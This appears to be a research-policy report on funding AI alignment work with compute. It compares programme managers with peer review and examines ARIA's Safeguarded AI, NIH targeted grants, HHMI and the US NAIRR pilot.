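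In alignment, an interpretability team with a popular open model and ready-made software has the same advantage over a team with a new theory of how models acquire aims. The second team may need months just to design an experiment. A funder could judge new research agendas separately and give their teams small blocks of compute to build and test tools. Britain's Gateway award is about the right size for this, but the early work mostly takes people's time, which the award doesn't pay for.

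## How well programme managers pick, steer and stop projects

Peer reviewers usually judge a project once, before it starts. A programme manager can misjudge a project at first and still get good results by noticing that it is failing and moving its resources to a better one. A fair comparison with peer review therefore has to cover both which projects managers choose and what they do after the award.

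The job of programme manager comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, which the American government founded in 1958. In 2007 Congress authorised ARPA-E, a version for energy research. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, say its charter makes it "look much like DARPA". Most of the statistical evidence comes from ARPA-E, because it has let outside researchers study its internal records. ARIA, the British version of DARPA, runs the programme closest to alignment research.

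### How the ARPA model works

Fuchs (2019), in *ARPA*, contrasts DARPA with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that funds leading biomedical researchers and gives them a lot of freedom. The two differ in whether ideas start with investigators or with a mission, and in whether investigators or the funder's staff control a project once it is running. DARPA relies on a mission and powerful staff. A compute programme could adopt only one of these, for example by setting a mission and then letting the funded investigators run their own projects.

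At ARIA, for example, programme directors typically serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to the agency's *Term-limited by design* (2026). ARIA expects the time limit to create urgency and push directors to drop failing work. A director chooses a problem, publishes a thesis about how to solve it, divides the work into technical areas and invites proposals for each.

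ARIA's selection rules let reviewers advise on proposals but not decide which ones go forward. The director and a technical colleague first check each proposal's quality separately, and reject it at this stage only if both find it too weak. The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside the agency, then assess the rest. Reviewers score the technical content but do not rank the proposals, and the rules state that "No technical reviewer has the power to advance or reject candidates".

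After meeting the reviewers, the director proposes a portfolio, a set of projects that should achieve more together than separately. The director can overrule the reviewers but has to defend the portfolio to colleagues at a formal meeting, and the chief executive makes the final decision. Directors must stand aside from any proposal in which they have a conflict of interest.

Suppose three reviewers give two proposals marks out of five. One gets 4, 4 and 4, and the other gets 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.7. A panel that ranks by average will prefer the first. A director can ask the third reviewer what is wrong with the second proposal and decide whether the flaw is fatal. In alignment, the low score may come from someone who thinks the whole research agenda is hopeless, and a director is free to disregard that score.

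The director checks projects against milestones while they run. ARIA's call for teams to build software tools for its AI safety programme offered projects of 27 or 30 months, with a "go/no-go" decision after 12 months on whether to continue or end each one, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

### Whether alignment suits the model

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, argue that this way of working suits only research that serves a mission, where the technology is at the start of its S-curve and the existing system for developing new technology is working badly. An S-curve is a common pattern in which a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all.

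Alignment has a mission, but a manager also needs targets concrete enough to judge whether a project is getting closer to them. One such target is detecting deception in a particular model nine times out of ten. Explaining how models acquire aims is not concrete enough, and a manager who pursued it would be relying on taste, much as a reviewer does.

Alignment is a young field, so a focused push might bring rapid gains. But plotting its progress on an S-curve requires an agreed measure of performance, which the field lacks. And if future AI systems differ greatly from today's, the manager may have put that effort into the wrong approach.

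The third condition fits best, because companies have little commercial reason to fund some safety work, and they keep many of their results private. But they are very efficient at work that makes their products more capable or reliable. A manager who funds work that companies are about to do anyway will waste money, and ARIA came close to doing this.

### Choosing against the average score

Goldstein and Kearney's *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024) is the first quantitative study of individual discretion in research funding. It uses ARPA-E's internal selection records to compare the projects that programme directors chose with those that traditional peer review would have favoured. Directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea. As a result, ARPA-E funded more uncertain and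 more creative research.

This is good evidence that managers choose differently from panels. It doesn't show that they choose better, because nobody can observe what the rejected proposals would have achieved. Individual reviewers' scores are also very noisy. If one of three reviewers happens to score a mediocre proposal generously, it will look like a bold idea that divides experts. A manager who favours proposals that divide reviewers will pick some of these by mistake, though reading the reviewers' comments should help to weed them out.

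ARPA-E's choices have had mixed results. A study in *Nature Energy*, which Goldstein also worked on, found that start-ups with ARPA-E funding produced more patents than comparable firms but had no clear advantage in business. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, an agency spokesperson objected that the study left out start-ups that had grown from university research. Goldstein thought the comparison still mattered because the agency's critics assume that risky projects do worse than safe ones.

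Two studies of older American agencies examine staff discretion without the rest of the ARPA model, and they reach different conclusions. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, examined a National Science Foundation scheme that let programme officers make small exploratory grants without external review. They judged it highly successful at supporting research with transformative results, but officers used it far less than the rules allowed. Staff who are given discretion evidently won't always take risks with it, particularly where peer review is the normal and safer choice.

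The clearest evidence against letting officials overrule experts comes from *Administrative discretion in scientific funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020), which studied postdoctoral fellowships at the National Institutes of Health. Reviewers scored the applicants, but staff could depart from the scores when making awards. The reviewers' judgements were better than the staff's at predicting who would go on to an independent research career.

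The fellowship evidence applies only partly to ARPA-style programmes, because a fellowship officer chooses promising people, has no portfolio to assemble and can't redirect the work later. Success was also measured by academic careers, which academic reviewers should be good at predicting. However, a compute programme that gives standing allocations to promising researchers would resemble the fellowships quite closely and should probably trust its reviewers. A programme that needs several experiments to fit together is more like ARPA-E.

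### The value of stopping early

Most public funders rarely intervene after making a grant, but ARPA-E staff can end a project or change its budget or timetable. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) calls these powers "real options", a term from finance for the right to change an investment as information arrives, and describes how staff used them to manage risk. The agency's records can't show how much intervening helped, because every project came with these options and there was no comparison group of similar projects that managers had to leave alone.

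A hypothetical compute programme shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose it has 1,000,000 GPU-hours, each full project takes 100,000, and a quarter of projects are worth finishing. If every project runs to the end, the programme completes ten, of which an average of 2.5 are worth finishing.

Now suppose the first 20,000 hours reveal which projects are good. The manager stops the three-quarters that are not, so the average project uses 20,000 hours plus a quarter of the remaining 80,000, or 40,000 in all. The programme can start 25 projects and complete about six good ones.

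The manager doesn't have to be perfect. One who stops all the bad projects but also half of the good ones can start about 33 projects and complete about four good ones. But if the early results carry no information and the manager continues half of the projects at random, the average project uses 60,000 hours. The programme can then start about 17 projects and complete only about two good ones, which is worse than never stopping anything.

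The power to stop projects is valuable when early results are informative. Early results will often be informative for a method of detecting deception, because a team can try it on a small model with known answers. They will be much less informative for research on behaviour that appears only in large models.

Compute is also easier to reallocate than grants, because a manager can move GPU-hours from one team to another in a day, whereas ending a grant may end someone's job. But the programme in this example needs a queue of good teams ready to use the freed hours.

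Peer review could get some of this benefit if a panel released compute hours in stages, but a panel that meets twice a year would leave teams waiting months between stages.

### A comparison nobody has run

No one seems to have run a randomised comparison of programme managers and peer review. A funder could do so by having a manager and a panel each choose ten projects from the same pool of proposals. It would support the projects that both chose, then draw lots among those that only one chose. Years later, assessors who don't know who picked which project would compare the results.

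Such a trial would have to be large. If the manager's choices succeeded 40% of the time and the panel's 20%, a funder would need about 80 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A programme that makes thirty awards a year would take more than five years to fund that many. The trial would test only selection. To test steering, the funder would have to randomly assign some projects to active managers and others to fixed awards, and judge both by the same measure of success.

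Until someone does this, the case for programme managers rests on studies of energy research and on individual programmes. Of these programmes, ARIA's Safeguarded AI is the most relevant to alignment, and it has changed a great deal in under three years.

### What Safeguarded AI set out to do

David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, was the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page originally gave the programme's aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI", with a budget of £59 million. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, joined as scientific director, according to ARIA's *Building for breakthroughs* (2025).

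The central idea was a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only when there is a mathematical proof that the action is safe enough. If an AI helped to run a power grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves and a specification of what is acceptable, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI would have to submit its plan with a proof that the plan meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof and block the plan if the proof failed.

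A proof can be extremely hard to find but is comparatively easy to check, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. But a proof covers only what the model and specification describe. If the engineers forget that a storm can bring down two power lines at once, a valid proof may offer little protection.

The original thesis, from early 2024, divided the work into three areas: mathematical foundations and tools, machine learning to produce the plans and proofs, and applications such as energy grids and clinical trials. It also had a political aim. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that successful demonstrations were supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

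The project list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages shows how a manager builds a portfolio. It has 22 theory teams, two of them led by independent researchers. Together, the teams were to write a single document defining precisely the languages in which people and AI systems would write models, specifications and proofs. Six of the project titles refer to categories, the subject of category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics about how structures fit together.

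An ordinary machine learning panel would probably not have chosen this group. That could mean the director saw something the field had missed, or that the programme depended heavily on one person's taste in mathematics. The list also includes other approaches, such as learning theory, so the programme didn't bet entirely on category theory.

### Changes of course

| Time | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | ARIA cancels the £18m machine learning area and moves the money to tools |
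| Early 2026 | It drops the planned second round of funding for applications such as energy grids and turns to cybersecurity |
| By April 2026 | Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaces Dalrymple, who becomes technical adviser |
| May 2026 | It publishes the revised thesis and a £20m call for cybersecurity projects |
| October 2026 | It announces eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22m |

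ARIA's most dramatic change was to cancel its plan to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to one non-profit organisation. It had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. AI companies were improving their models faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he now thought they would soon produce many of the abilities that the money was supposed to develop.

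In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple describes telling colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says he had not thought of abandoning the selection. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

The applications work changed for a similar reason. ARIA had wanted to show that using powerful AI through a gatekeeper could be much safer than giving people general access to it. This assumed that companies might not make the riskiest systems openly available, which ARIA considered false by early 2026. Ammann also thought international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

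The new plan is to use AI to write software together with proofs that it is secure. This used to be extremely laborious. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity projects, notes that it took about 27 person-years to prove that the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, were correct. It also cites a test in which general-purpose language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another.

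Teams work in eight-week sprints. They spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, and an independent team spends the seventh trying to break into it. In the eighth week, the original teams review the results and choose a new target, which ARIA must approve. A peer panel could not realistically reconsider every project every eight weeks.

ARIA expects teams to budget up to £200,000 per sprint for compute, on average. Over seven sprints, that would come to up to £1.4 million, around half of a typical award of £2.5 million to £3.5 million. Teams get money and can buy whatever compute suits the next target, so ARIA doesn't have to guess a year ahead how many GPU-hours they will need.

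Projects were also due to start quickly, on 1 September, about fifteen weeks after the call opened on 20 May. A team can wait nine months for time on the American supercomputers. But the director's preparation took longer. Dalrymple took up the post around mid-2023, published the thesis in early 2024 and had the programme running by the middle of that year. ARIA's next group of directors could apply from August 2026 for a start in May 2027. A new compute programme that needed a director would face similar delays before it could benefit from quick decisions.

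In December 2026 the programme was still accepting proposals in cybersecurity. It now reviews them every quarter and may fund none, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so there are no results yet to show whether the changes were wise.

### Flexibility or dependence on one thesis

On the favourable reading, Safeguarded AI worked as the ARPA model is meant to. Its director noticed that the world had changed, admitted that a large part of the plan no longer made sense and stopped it before ARIA had spent most of the money. Peer reviewers choosing the best of five proposals might have picked a respectable one without asking whether anyone still needed the work. Even if they had asked, a normal grant would have run to its end date.

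ARIA also stopped carefully, leaving the contracts of existing tool-building teams unchanged and letting the first round of application projects finish. The decision involved three senior colleagues as well as Dalrymple, and the agency explained its reasons publicly. The change of director went smoothly, which suggests that the programme could survive without its founder.

The less favourable reading is that ARIA had to change course because it had built a £59 million programme on one person's forecast. Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Many people in AI underestimated its progress, but a funder with several independent programmes would have had some that assumed faster progress from the start. ETC Group, a campaign organisation, includes a "'Great Man' theory" among the ideas it thinks ARIA is based on.

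The changes also hurt other people. Up to five teams had spent months preparing for a competition that ARIA then cancelled. One of the application teams, at the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and identified uses for the technology. With no second round, it must hope for one of the few extensions mentioned on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Good researchers may be reluctant to apply if they expect this to happen often.

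The new leaders did not bring a completely fresh view either. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026 and has the final say on projects, had led DARPA's HACMS programme, which used mathematical proofs to protect vehicles, including a helicopter, from hackers. That experience makes her well qualified to judge the new plan, but also less likely than an outsider to ask whether proofs are the right approach.

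The favourable reading seems right about the cancellation, because AI had overtaken the reason for the £18 million project and spending the money anyway would have been hard to defend. The unfavourable reading is stronger on how the programme began, since ARIA could have funded smaller projects on two or three rival theses and expanded whichever held up. Each project would then have had less money, perhaps too little to build the tools.

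Most of the new work protects computer systems from attackers, which is different from alignment. Secure software would also help to contain AI agents, and one of the eight new projects is about doing that. Ammann's thesis lists the reliability of AI as an open question on which the programme depends, and includes a plan to monitor whether alignment methods keep working as models improve. The programme began as an attempt to make advanced AI safe, but it now partly relies on other people to do so. Its director had good reasons for the change, but an alignment researcher who had been counting on the programme for compute would have had no say in it.

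## Whether targeted funding changes what researchers study

A programme manager can set compute aside for a problem they consider urgent, but researchers still have to choose to work on it. Most of those who could are busy with something else, which they may have spent ten years learning to do well. Mission direction therefore depends on whether offering resources can draw researchers to a new subject, and on how good their work there is. The best evidence on both questions comes from medicine.

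### The price of moving a scientist

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs two kinds of grant competition. In open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything within the agency's broad remit. In targeted ones, the NIH names a subject and reserves money for it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses the difference between them to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

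NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where they have no active grants. Thomas Insel, who ran the NIH's mental health institute, also wanted to support risky work that might do badly in ordinary review. Someone might give much the same reasons for directing alignment compute.

Targeted awards were 8 or 9% larger than open ones in the same research area and year. If scientists could change subject freely, they would enter whichever competition paid better until the expected returns were equal. A lasting gap must therefore compensate them for something, and Myers argues that it is for changing subject.

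Myers measured how far a scientist would have to move by comparing the text of each call with scientists' earlier papers. For this, Myers used the method for finding related articles in PubMed, a database of medical papers. This method scores the terms that two texts share and gives rare terms more weight. If one shared term is a hundred times rarer than another and both texts use the two equally often, the rarer term adds a hundred times as much to the score.

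This produced about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call. The chance rose with the money on offer and with how close the call was to the scientist's past work. But larger sums also attract rivals, who deter applicants, so a simple comparison understates the effect of money. Myers corrected for this by predicting how many rivals each scientist would expect. In one version of the model, the correction raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%. Even so, a standard deviation of closeness (a typical difference between scientists) affected the chance of applying about four times as much as a standard deviation of money.

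Comparing the two effects implies that shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier draft put this at an extra $1 million a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same animals, and a typical one would be work on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The team would need the fourfold increase just to prefer the typical project to the very similar one.

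Few scientists work on topics close enough to a funding call to be drawn to it. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the closest 1% of scientists had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

Expected funding is the size of an award multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder can increase it by raising either. A 10% chance of 100,000 GPU-hours is worth 10,000 hours on average, while a 20% chance of 200,000 is worth 40,000. A compute programme could therefore reach the fourfold increase by doubling both, provided the larger awards didn't attract enough extra applicants to lower the chance of winning again.

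### What targeted calls achieve

Paying scientists to change direction can still be worthwhile. Myers found that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue them. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) adds that winners who change direction stay with the new one, and that targeted grants lead to at least as many publications as open ones.

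The slides also warn that these results apply to the scale at which the NIH used targeted calls. Targeted calls received only 14% of applications in the sample Myers used to measure productivity. The average targeted competition attracted about 25 applications, against 367 for an open one, and a smaller proportion of the targeted applications came from people new to NIH funding. A funder that put all its compute into targeted calls would probably run out of researchers who were already close to its subjects, and would then have to offer more to attract each additional one.

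A Swedish study casts doubt on whether the funding itself changes what researchers study. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, compared the topics of targeted calls with those of scientists' research. Applicants shifted their research towards a call's topics more than similar scientists who hadn't applied. But winners shifted no more than unsuccessful applicants, and differences in how much the two groups published afterwards did not explain this.

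Perhaps writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators that they keep even if they are rejected. Or the calls may have attracted scientists who were already moving toward the topic, in which case the funding didn't change what anyone studied. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have separated these explanations. If the first is right, a funder changes what some rejected applicants study without funding them. This would work less well with compute, since a team that needs 500 GPUs at once and doesn't get them may be unable to run its experiment.

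Even when funding moves research towards a problem, some of the benefits may go elsewhere. In a study that Myers summarises, half of the patents from additional NIH funding were for diseases other than the intended one. This is welcome in medicine, but it could be a problem in alignment if a method for understanding models turned out to be most useful for making them more capable.

### The pivot penalty

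Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tended to have. This pattern held across fields, career stages and funding contexts, and they concluded that adapting to new problems is becoming harder.

The penalty for changing subject also appeared in research on COVID-19. This is useful evidence because researchers might otherwise change subject mainly when their old work is going badly, which would make moving look worse than it is. The pandemic gave successful researchers a reason to move too.

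In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data but thought the study neglected the benefits of changing direction. The reviewer also suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. A newcomer's paper may get few citations simply because nobody in the field knows its author. A low average can also hide a few moves that open up a subject, and those may be what the funder of a young field wants.

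The scientists who answer targeted calls are mostly those whose work is already closest to the topic, which may explain why Myers found targeted grants at least as productive as open ones despite the penalty. A small change of topic may only cost the funder money, but a large one probably hurts the research too.

Researchers' reluctance to change subjects also has an advantage, because it keeps some of them working on unfashionable subjects that may later become valuable. The lecture slides include a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers neglect technologies that nobody can sell yet, because a rival may overtake their work before demand arrives. More competition makes this neglect worse. A compute programme that drew everyone to this year's priority could leave nobody working on subjects that become priorities later.

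### Old work under a new name

Researchers can also answer a funding call without changing what they study, by describing their existing work in the funder's language. For example, a team that makes image recognition more reliable could start calling the same experiments alignment research. Nobody seems to have measured how common this relabelling is, but it affects how much weight the other evidence deserves.

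Measures based on text cannot easily distinguish a new subject from a new vocabulary. If Myers's applicants were partly rewording old projects, they changed subject less than their scores indicate, and getting a scientist to change subject costs more than he estimated. The Swedish result has a similar weakness, because winners and losers may both have kept using terms they picked up while writing their proposals.

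Broad themes make relabelling easier. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus. The NIH call that included a Zika vaccine was titled "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens" and also covered drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses. Someone already working on one of those bacteria could have applied without changing their research. "AI safety" is at least as broad, given that the Center for AI Safety's cluster supported a study of Android malware.

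Relabelling does little harm if the old work serves the theme, since extra compute may let the team do more of it. But a funder may count the applications and wrongly conclude that it has created new alignment research. Asking applicants what they would do without the award would help a little, though they have a reason to exaggerate. It would be better to have a specialist compare each proposal with the team's last few papers and look for a new question, method or experiment.

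### Long appointments and freedom to change direction

Scientists also change direction when a funder gives them time and lets them choose what to study. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity that Fuchs contrasted with DARPA because of the freedom it gives researchers, typically appoints investigators for five years and renews most of them at least once. An NIH project grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project.

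Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, illustrate the difference with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who proposed three projects to the NIH in 1980. Reviewers liked two of them but unanimously rejected the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop that project. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that failure would probably end his funding. It was working four years later, when the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting techniques.

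To find out whether HHMI's terms encourage such gambles, Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because HHMI chooses exceptional scientists, Azoulay's team compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes rather than with ordinary NIH grantees. The prizewinners worked in the same fields and depended largely on the NIH for funding.

They then estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as career age, type of laboratory, past funding and earlier highly cited papers. They gave each prize winner with an estimated chance *p* a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), so one with a 50% chance counted fully and one with a 10% chance counted a ninth as much. After removing people with no good counterpart in the other group, they had 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. For publications, they compared how much each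 group's output changed after the appointments.

| Outcome | HHMI investigators compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 5% | 55% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 97% more |
| Papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before | 35% more |
| Overlap in subject keywords before and after appointment | About 10% lower |

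HHMI investigators had more big successes and more failures, and changed topics more often. The extra failures make it harder to argue that HHMI just picked people who were about to succeed. But it may have picked people who were about to branch out, and the weighting can't correct for that. Its investigators also had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding.

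These results are hard to reconcile with the case for stopping projects early. Azoulay told MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." If a team expects to lose its compute after 20,000 disappointing GPU-hours, it has a reason to propose a project that is likely to succeed. HHMI partly avoids this problem because an investigator can abandon a failing project and keep the appointment. A compute programme could similarly let a team use its remaining hours on another alignment question, though the manager would then have fewer hours to move to other teams.

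HHMI's investigators also chose which subjects to move to. The study gives no reason to think they would have moved as readily to a subject HHMI had chosen for them.

### Competitive and block funding in Japan

Japan allows a comparison between competitive and block funding. In the early 2000s, research groups at its national universities received block funding through a standard allowance of roughly $15,000 to $35,000 a year, and their members could also compete for peer-reviewed grants. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, asked scientists how they had paid for the work behind a particular paper and analysed 1,399 replies. They classed a project as competitive if at least a quarter of its money came from competitive sources.

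They judged a paper's novelty by whether it cited unusual combinations of journals. Suppose two journals account for 1% and 2% of the entries in a million pairs. By chance, they would appear together about 200 times. If they appear together only 20 times, the combination is ten times rarer than expected, and a paper with several such combinations counts as novel.

Wang and colleagues found that competitively funded projects were on average more novel than those with block funding, although they had expected the opposite. This advantage held only for high-status researchers, such as senior and male scientists. Among junior researchers and women, projects with block funding were more novel. Wang and colleagues suspect that review panels are less open to unusual ideas from low-status researchers.

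The funding was not assigned at random, so other explanations are possible. For example, senior scientists may save their boldest ideas for large grants and use the allowance for routine work. An unusual mix of references is also a rough sign of novelty and does not measure the idea's quality.

Still, the result is a reason to allocate some compute without project competitions. A funder could give several universities or safety groups a modest block of GPU-hours each to share out internally. This might help junior researchers with unusual ideas, as long as the head of the group didn't keep the hours. The funder would have to restrict the hours to alignment research, because a university could otherwise reasonably spend them on other fields, such as chemistry.

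### Whom compute can bring into alignment

None of these studies tests whether access to compute changes what AI safety researchers study, and no recent study seems to have done so. Applying these findings to alignment therefore takes some guesswork.

Myers's price for changing direction may be too high for people who already train or study language models. He attributes part of the cost to equipment, since a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. These researchers can switch to alignment without replacing their equipment, because the same GPUs can run almost any machine learning experiment. If they are also short of compute, an award may appeal to them more than its cash value suggests. A safety theme in a public compute call, like the one in the American pilot, will probably attract mainly this group.

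Mathematicians need almost no compute for their work, so there may be no number of GPU-hours that would persuade them to switch to alignment. Economists may have more use for a supercomputer, but they also tend to stay near their own subject. In Myers's other example, which starts from a paper on the economics of drug discovery, even the more distant of the possible next projects was about research in the drug industry. Moving from there to alignment is a far bigger change than any whose cost he estimated. Bringing in such people probably takes salaries, colleagues who know the field and several years of security, so it matters that The Alignment Project offers outsiders money as well as compute.

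Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher whose work is close to alignment will switch for 20,000 GPU-hours, and one whose work is slightly further away needs 80,000. A programme with 1,000,000 hours could recruit 50 of the closer researchers or 12 of the more distant ones. To justify choosing the 12, each would have to contribute about four times as much to the field. That is possible if the 50 all share the same assumptions and the 12 don't, but a funder would need a specific reason to expect it.

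Newcomers also need time. In the HHMI study, the two groups' output stayed close for about three years after the appointments, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five, even though they were outstanding scientists who mostly remained within biology. A funder who thinks alignment has three years left should therefore give most of its compute to people already near the subject, while one who expects ten years has much more reason to recruit from further away.

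AI agents may shorten the time researchers need to switch fields. An economist who can ask an agent to write and run an experiment has less need to learn engineering first. The economist would still have to learn which alignment questions are worth asking, and agents are not yet much help with that. Most of the evidence on switching predates such agents.

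## What the US research resource did with a safety theme

The United States opened the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in early 2024 with a safety-themed call for proposals to use public compute. The pilot gives researchers and teachers free supercomputer time, cloud credits and access to AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, other agencies lend machines, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI contribute services. The government chose the theme, and peer reviewers judged the proposals within it.

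### The first call

The NAIRR Pilot emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" in its first call. The phrase came from President Biden's executive order setting up the pilot, so politicians had chosen the theme before any reviewer saw a proposal.

The organisers listed five research aims:

- testing and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making them easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
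- making them less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail
- ensuring that they respect societal values and obey safety guarantees

Only the last aim is clearly alignment research, though work on testing and interpretability often contributes to it. Researchers could still propose projects on other subjects, such as healthcare or the environment, but the organisers would consider them "secondarily".

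Fit with the theme was the first of six criteria. The others were readiness and the prospect of near-term progress, technical feasibility, need for the pilot's machines, the team's experience, and the resource estimate. The organisers published no weights, so a reviewer could consider fit first and still decide on feasibility. None of the criteria covered how much a successful project would reduce the risks from AI. Weinberg would have called this an external question, and the pilot addressed it only by choosing a theme.

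Two of the conditions are a poor fit for some alignment work. Projects had to finish within six months, which is little time for a team that must first work out which experiment to run. All results also had to be open and publishable. That is a sensible rule for a public machine, but a researcher who finds a reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards may have good reason to keep the details private.

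### The first 35 awards

Antypas (2024), in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*, reported more than 150 requests. In May 2024 NSF and the Energy Department announced 35 awards, fewer than one for every four requests. According to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*, NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan said 50 projects had received positive reviews but there were not enough resources for them all. So about 15 positively reviewed projects seem to have received nothing in that round.

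Of the 35 projects, 27 used systems that NSF funds. Most of these went to Delta, a University of Illinois machine, according to NCSA, which runs it. NYU's Tandon School of Engineering announced 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta for work on vision models, enough to run about 11 GPUs continuously for six months. The University of Utah announced 20,000 hours for a study of how to compress language models without damaging what they have learned.

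The other eight projects used Energy Department systems, including Summit. Since Summit held most of the pilot's computing capacity, these eight may have had more compute available than the other 27 combined. The number of projects on a subject is therefore a poor measure of how much compute went to it.

The number of alignment projects among the 35 depends on the definition of alignment. A reasonable rule counts a project if its main question is how to make an AI system do what people intend, or how to check that it does. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) gives eight examples of the work, which can be sorted under this rule as follows.

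| Example | Within the five aims? | Alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security of language models | Yes | Probably |
| Privacy and federated models, which learn from data that stay with their owners | Yes | No |
| Synthetic data that protect privacy | Yes | No |
| Securing medical imaging data | Probably | No |
| Deepfake detection | Unclear | No |
| Mapping permafrost damage by satellite | No | No |
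| A foundation model for aquatic sciences | No | No |
| Identifying agricultural pests | No | No |

About half of the examples fit the theme, and one fits alignment. The share of all awards that went to alignment may differ from one in eight, because the first row may cover several projects and agencies like to pick varied examples. A proper count would require applying the rule to all 35 abstracts, which the pilot publishes.

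Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) describes two awards, one for robotics and one for computer vision in hospitals. A Drexel University project on the transparency and oversight of language models would count as alignment. It was probably one of the 35, since Drexel Magazine's *Guardrails for AI Technology* mentions the same five aims and a White House ceremony that May.

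More of the examples count under a looser definition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, an analysis of NSF's AI grants, sorted research on trustworthy AI into interpretability, robustness or safety, fairness, and privacy. Four of the eight examples in the table would fit these categories, so an agency could truthfully report that half of its examples served "trustworthy AI" even though only one served alignment.

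Oddly, a project on farm pests won compute under a safety theme when some 15 favourably reviewed projects did not. There may have been few good safety proposals, or reviewers may have cared more about readiness than the theme. The agencies also wanted variety, and Panchanathan praised the "unbelievable span" of the awards in geography, ideas and applications. A national programme has good political reasons to spread its awards across states and sciences, but this weakens a theme.

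### How the focus areas changed

By September 2025, under President Donald Trump, the pilot had six new focus areas (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*). Safety no longer had its own list. Interpretability, security and trust shared one item with AI for scientific discovery. The other five items were automation and design, the use of sensitive data, combining simulations with AI, open-source tools, and training the workforce. The earlier aims on adversarial attacks, societal values and safety guarantees were no longer included.

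An interpretability team could still apply easily, and "Benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" was among the suggested uses. A team that wanted to know whether a model pursues aims its developers never intended would have had to present this as a question about trust. The shared item was also ambiguous. It covered methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust", which a strict reviewer could take to mean that a method had to do both.

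The six criteria stayed almost the same, with fit to the focus areas still first. The organisers could change what reviewers rewarded by editing the focus areas, without replacing a reviewer or rewriting the review process. How well a theme protects alignment research therefore depends partly on who can edit it.

The change was more than a retreat, though. In April 2025, NSF listed advancing "public trust in AI" as one of the resource's four overall goals. By September, it had changed that goal to advancing interpretability, security and trust, which is closer to actual research.

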